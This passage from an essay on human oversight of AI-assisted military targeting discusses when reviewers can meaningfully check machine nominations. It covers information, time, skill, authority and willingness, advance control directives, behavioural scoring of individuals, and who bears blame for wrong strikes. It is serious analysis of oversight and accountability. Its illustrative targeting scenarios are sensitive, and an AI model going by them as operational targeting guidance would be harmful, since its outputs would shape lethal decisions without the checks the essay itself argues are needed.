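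The school is the easiest of the three mistakes to catch, because a recent picture contradicts the record. A reviewer can catch the swapped track by replaying about five minutes of video, but only if the software has kept it. For the man with the phone, every record may be current and the score may correctly reflect the evidence. If the force has no source who knows him, the reviewer can only guard against a mistake by refusing the nomination.

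## Must a person review every output?

The only remaining protection for the man carrying his brother's phone was a reviewer willing to refuse the nomination. Military writers, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether a person must review every such output, partly because they mean different things by "review".

### Five conditions, and a sixth

Review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, time, and skill to judge an output and the authority to reject it, and if a rejection changes what happens. In their 2026 framework for overseeing AI, Gaube and colleagues group similar conditions under two requirements. Overseers must be able to tell that something is wrong and have the power to act on it.

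A reviewer without information can reject nominations only at random. Evidence helps if it tends to look different when the machine is wrong. Suppose one in ten loads nominated as launchers is actually pipe, so the odds of an error are 1 to 9. A photograph of a long load under a tarpaulin is equally likely whether the load is a launcher or pipe, so the odds stay at 1 to 9 however long the reviewer studies it. If a radar image shows a pattern 20 times as likely with pipe as with a launcher, the odds become 20 to 9, and the probability of an error rises from 10 to 69 percent.

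The reviewer also has to notice the evidence and interpret it correctly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that integrated interfaces hide layers of processing, which makes it hard for operators to question where data came from. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* raises the related problem of who controls the "choice architecture", the options a person gets to choose from. A commander offered two ways of striking the truck can choose how to strike it, but not whether to accept that it carries a launcher.

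Reviewers also need time, but how much depends on the evidence. A reviewer may need two seconds with a clear picture of a playground, but would gain nothing from two hours with the tarpaulin photograph. A minimum review time would therefore be crude, though easy to enforce. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey's worry about speed applies most where a delay would bring in new evidence.

The skill a reviewer needs depends on the error. Almost anyone could recognise the playground, but few people could spot a switched track. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* treats users' ability to exercise appropriate judgement as a central issue, alongside bias in the system. That ability can decline as people use the system. Gaube and colleagues cite a study of Polish endoscopists by Budzyń and colleagues. After the clinics introduced AI, the share of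 unassisted colonoscopies that detected a precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, but imagery analysts who mostly confirm boxes could plausibly lose skill in the same way.

A reviewer does not need the authority to refuse, as long as an objection reaches someone who has it. In the Minab case, the analyst's 2019 remarks apparently reached nobody who acted on them. Even reviewers with that authority may have little effect if the software can resubmit a rejected nomination to someone else the next day. If each reviewer independently has a 50 percent chance of catching the error, a wrong nomination that gets up to three attempts has an 87.5 percent chance of approval.

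The five conditions together are not enough. An officer who expects a reprimand for slowing down the target list may meet all of them and still approve everything. Gaube and colleagues include willingness among the things an overseer needs, and it belongs on this list as a sixth condition. The six conditions give a reviewer an opportunity to catch mistakes, but they don't guarantee success, because the evidence that would expose an error may not exist. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and by that standard a well-equipped cell that catches nothing has failed.

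An organisation can also meet every condition even if no one person does. For example, the analyst may have the image and the skill, the lawyer the time, and the commander the authority. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode describes agency in targeting as distributed across many places and networked systems, and warns against treating this as a simple problem to solve. Adding overseers can make the division worse. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other.

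### A human judgement each time

The most demanding position is that a person must individually judge each output that may lead to force. The philosopher Peter Asaro defended a version of this in 2012, arguing that people may not delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a statutory minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions.

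The argument has two main premises. The moral premise is that somebody should have considered this particular target and be able to give reasons for attacking it. The technical premise is that engineers train these systems instead of programming them rule by rule, and Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that nobody can reliably predict their behaviour outside their training conditions. Approval given in advance might therefore cover behaviour that nobody foresaw. The group accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy and that operators are prone to automation bias, so it doesn't claim that a human will always decide well.

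Taken literally, reviewing "every output" would mean reviewing every detection, which could leave less time for the cases that matter. The detector in the earlier example produced 1,089 detections from 100,000 vehicles. Ten such scans a day would produce 10,890 detections, and reviewing them at a minute each would take about 181 of the 240 hours that ten round-the-clock posts provide. Reviewers would spend most of their day on detections that nobody was going to act on, and the remaining 59 hours would not cover a full check of even 300 nominations, which would take 67.5 hours.

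Requiring a person to judge each nomination, rather than every output, avoids most of this burden. However, *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that a request to approve or veto a specific strike comes "far too late" in the process. In the truck example, this objection holds if the reviewer can judge only the final proposal, but it is weaker if the reviewer can also re-examine the label, the track and the intercept.

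### Control set in advance

Annett and Giordano are among the writers who think people can exercise control earlier, through testing, limits on use and approval of a whole class of outputs. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop evaluating AI by whether a human is in or on the loop and instead ask how far people keep control of the process. Schraagen (2024) argues that meaningful control over military systems is possible because their autonomy is bounded. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2025) defends systems that extend a person's will and thinks people can use them while keeping both control and responsibility.

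These authors write mostly about autonomous weapons or military AI in general, but their approach carries over to intelligence. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, offers the most concrete tool, an "advance control directive". It resembles the document in which a patient decides about future medical care before becoming too ill to do so. For launchers, a commander might proceed like this (the details are invented):

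1. Staff test the detector on recent images from the area and record its misses and false alarms.
2. The commander approves a class of cases, such as launchers with a raised tube on one stretch of road, in clear daylight.
3. The approval expires after 48 hours and excludes anything within 500 metres of a settlement.
4. Software sends every case outside those limits to a person.

The premise behind the directive is that one careful decision about a class can be better than hundreds of hurried decisions about its members. If staff spend 40 hours preparing the directive and it covers 400 nominations, that averages six minutes per nomination. They can also do the work before anyone is under fire.

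But software then has to identify which cases belong to the class. If it misclassifies a crane as a raised tube, the crane will fall within the approved limits, however carefully the commander drafted them. The settlement rule likewise depends on a current map. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that testers need to evaluate the model together with its data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of work. A test at 100 nominations a day is weak evidence of how the same cell will perform at 5,000.

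INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, proposes a more flexible arrangement that moves authority between human-in-the-loop, on-the-loop and near-the-loop modes. This could keep a person reviewing the difficult cases. But a busy commander would have a reason to keep choosing the quickest mode, so someone would have to decide beforehand what justifies a switch.

### When a reviewer adds errors

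If a tested system makes fewer mistakes than people do, a human reviewer may do harm. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Hill and Gerras, writing for the US Army War College, ask whether an AI built to minimise human risk could make more compassionate decisions than a leader assisted by AI. They pose this as a question about national security decisions, not as a finding about target identification.

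The arithmetic behind the worry is sound. Suppose reviewers again reject half of the wrong nominations and 5 percent of the correct ones:

| Wrong nominations per 1,000 | Wrong ones stopped | Correct ones rejected | Total mistakes without review | Total mistakes with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 100 | 95 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 20 | 59 |

With the more accurate system, review nearly triples the number of mistakes. Experiments suggest this can happen in practice. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI alone was better than the people.

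Counting mistakes equally is hard to defend here, though. In the second row, review prevents ten wrong strikes but causes 49 real targets to be missed, so it is worthwhile if a wrong strike is at least 4.9 times as bad as a missed target. Many people would accept that ratio if the missed target were a lone truck in a town, since staff can look for it again tomorrow. They might not if each missed target were a launcher about to fire at a crowded base.

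The premise is also hard to establish, because no public error rate for Maven covers its current performance in a real campaign. Even a low average error rate would not be enough, because a bad software update can repeat one mistake across thousands of outputs, whereas different reviewers' mistakes are usually more scattered. Even where individual review adds errors, a force would need people to sample the outputs and stop the system when a pattern of errors appears.

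### Uses that nobody can check

Some uses may deserve a ban because no reviewer can verify the output. The main candidate is using behavioural data to mark individuals as members of an armed group. Few authors put the position exactly this way for decision-support software, but Ben Green, who researches technology and public policy, comes close. In his 2022 work on government algorithms, he argues that an agency should have to show evidence that its proposed human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, which would have a similar effect.

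A reviewer needs information that could contradict the machine's output. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives a civilian example. A risk system rates a defendant as likely to miss his court date because of how similar people behaved, although he fully intends to appear. A judge who rereads the inputs will find nothing wrong with them. Likewise, an analyst who rereads the travel records of a man flagged for moving like a courier will find no error in them, even if the man is not a courier. Approval from such a reviewer creates what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, which may be worse than admitting that nobody has checked.

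Defenders of such systems can reply that verification is sometimes possible. Phone metadata helped the CIA find bin Laden's courier, and a source who knows a suspect can confirm or reject a score. A complete ban on scoring would also give up useful leads, and analysts might simply search the same records by hand, with no measured error rate. These are good reasons to let analysts use scores when deciding whom to investigate, but they do not justify nominating someone on a score alone.

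The remaining dispute is whether to ban scores from nominations altogether or to require independent evidence each time one is used. The requirement is better in principle because it bars only the unverified cases. But commanders in Gaza reportedly relaxed this kind of requirement when they wanted more targets, so a state that adopts it would need to prevent commanders from waiving it.

### Tanks near a border

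Suppose software counts tanks in satellite images of 200 bases every morning and sends the totals to a warning centre. One base normally has 40 tanks, and today the software reports 95. The count does not directly trigger a strike, so a rule that covers only lethal decisions would not require anyone to check it.

A false count could still cause harm, for example by leading one side to raise its alert level and the other to respond. According to Breaking Defense, the NGA's former director said a human may need to double-check models used for warning and the safety of navigation, as well as for targeting. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) covers a request by two senior House members for a closed-door briefing on military AI. In the request, they claimed there had been a near-miss over a misidentified ship.

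Approving the class in advance works well here if an analyst still checks surprising results. If the detector independently finds each of the 40 tanks 90 percent of the time, it will report 36 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.9. A count of 32 or 40 is ordinary. Random misses can't produce a count of 95, but decoys could, and so could a software update that labels covered lorries as tanks. If four bases a day produce surprising counts and each check takes 15 minutes, an analyst needs one hour, compared with 50 hours to check all 200. Another two and a half hours would cover ten randomly chosen bases with ordinary counts, where the software may be missing tanks that have arrived.

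### Ninety seconds

Now suppose the truck has stopped within range of a base, and the commander has 90 seconds before a launcher could fire. By the earlier estimates, a reviewer could spend 30 seconds comparing the box with the pixels and 60 replaying four places where the track could have switched vehicles, which would leave no time to open the intercept.

A reviewer can still make an individual judgement, but its quality depends mostly on preparation. The commander could decide beforehand that a raised launcher in clear view is enough to act on and that a covered load is not, so the reviewer only has to decide whether a raised launcher is clearly visible. The commander also has to choose what happens if the 90 seconds run out. If the system holds fire, the base may be hit, and if it fires, the reviewer's failure to respond is treated as approval.

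This is the best case for acting on the machine's answer, provided testers have shown that it identifies covered trucks in that region more accurately than a hurried person does. Without such a test, the commander would be mistaking speed for accuracy. A ban would make little sense, because another camera angle could prove the output wrong.

### A name from phone and movement records

In the third case, a classifier uses phone and movement records to nominate a man as a target. A reviewer can confirm that the calls took place and that the phone travelled to a certain town. The reviewer would need another source to confirm who carried it or why, so without one, an extra hour of review or a second reviewer would help little.

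Approving the class makes matters worse. A commander who approves everyone scoring above a threshold may approve many people who do not belong to the group. In the earlier illustration, only about 14 percent of the people flagged did. It is also hard to show that the system errs less than people do, because the labels for such a test often come from earlier suspicion, and membership may remain in dispute after a strike. For this case, barring nominations based on the score alone is the most defensible of the four positions.

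### Chapa's questions

Joseph Chapa has proposed sorting such cases by first asking about the system. Oliverio reports that Chapa's questions concern how a system infers, how it fails and whether anyone can audit it. Chapa is a philosopher and Air Force pilot who served as his department's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, according to Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa*, which also lists his 2024 essay "Please Stop Saying 'Human In-The-Loop'". In September 2026 he testified at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026).

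The answers for the three cases differ a great deal (they are this section's illustrations, not Chapa's):

| Question | Tank count | Truck with 90 seconds | Man from phone records |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it infer? | From shapes that a person can also see | From a shape and a track, part of which a person can replay | From his resemblance to other people |
| How does it fail? | Decoys, snow and covered lorries, which staff can test | Similar trucks and switched tracks, which are harder to test in traffic | Borrowed phones and innocent contacts, at an unknown rate |
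| Can anyone audit it? | Yes, with later images | Partly, if staff keep the video and can inspect the truck | Seldom, because the truth may never come out |

The questions are useful because a programme office could answer them before a war, and a bad answer to the third would be a reason not to field the system for that purpose. But even if the answers are good, the reviewer may still have only 36 seconds and no authority, so the questions supplement the six conditions and don't replace them. Audits also have limits. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) argues that traceability is not accountability. Even a perfect log might show who clicked "approve" without establishing whether that person deserves the blame.

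### Who answers for a wrong strike?

Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had some control over what happened and either knew the relevant facts or should have known them. A reviewer who approved the truck after examining a good image that showed no sign of the pipe meets the first condition but not the second. That reviewer made a mistake but was not at fault. The reviewer would be at fault if they had skipped an available image, or had known for months that nobody could do the checks in time and never reported it.

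Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms caused by learning machines whose makers and operators could not predict their behaviour. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and concluded that nobody could fairly be blamed for some of their acts. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, examines who, if anyone, is responsible in such cases. Small Wars Journal raises the same concern about recommendation systems, where an "accountability void" arises when an operator can't follow the machine's reasoning.

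US officials deny that there is a gap. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said, "There is always a human responsible for the use of force. Full stop" (quoted in War Room, 2024). A government can assign responsibility to someone in every case, but if that person had no means of catching the error, the assignment only settles who will take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues cite her work in warning that overseers can become scapegoats for designers and organisations.

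The gap is narrower for targeting intelligence than for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because commanders make so many of the earlier decisions. Suppose a commander approves a list of 1,000 names knowing that about 10 percent are wrong. The commander chose to proceed despite being able to foresee about 100 errors, so not knowing which names are wrong is a much weaker excuse than not knowing that the list contains errors.

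Developers should answer for what they hid, misdescribed or failed to test. Suppose an update makes the detector label pipes as launchers. The developer bears most of the blame if it knew and said nothing, but the commander does if the developer gave a warning and the commander still kept the system running at 1,000 nominations an hour. A reviewer who had a clear image of the pipe and five minutes to study it would share the blame.

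Sometimes a strike will kill the wrong people even though everyone acted reasonably. It may be that no individual deserves blame in that case, but the state chose to use force and to accept the system's error rate. It owes the families an investigation, an explanation and compensation, whether or not it can find someone to punish.
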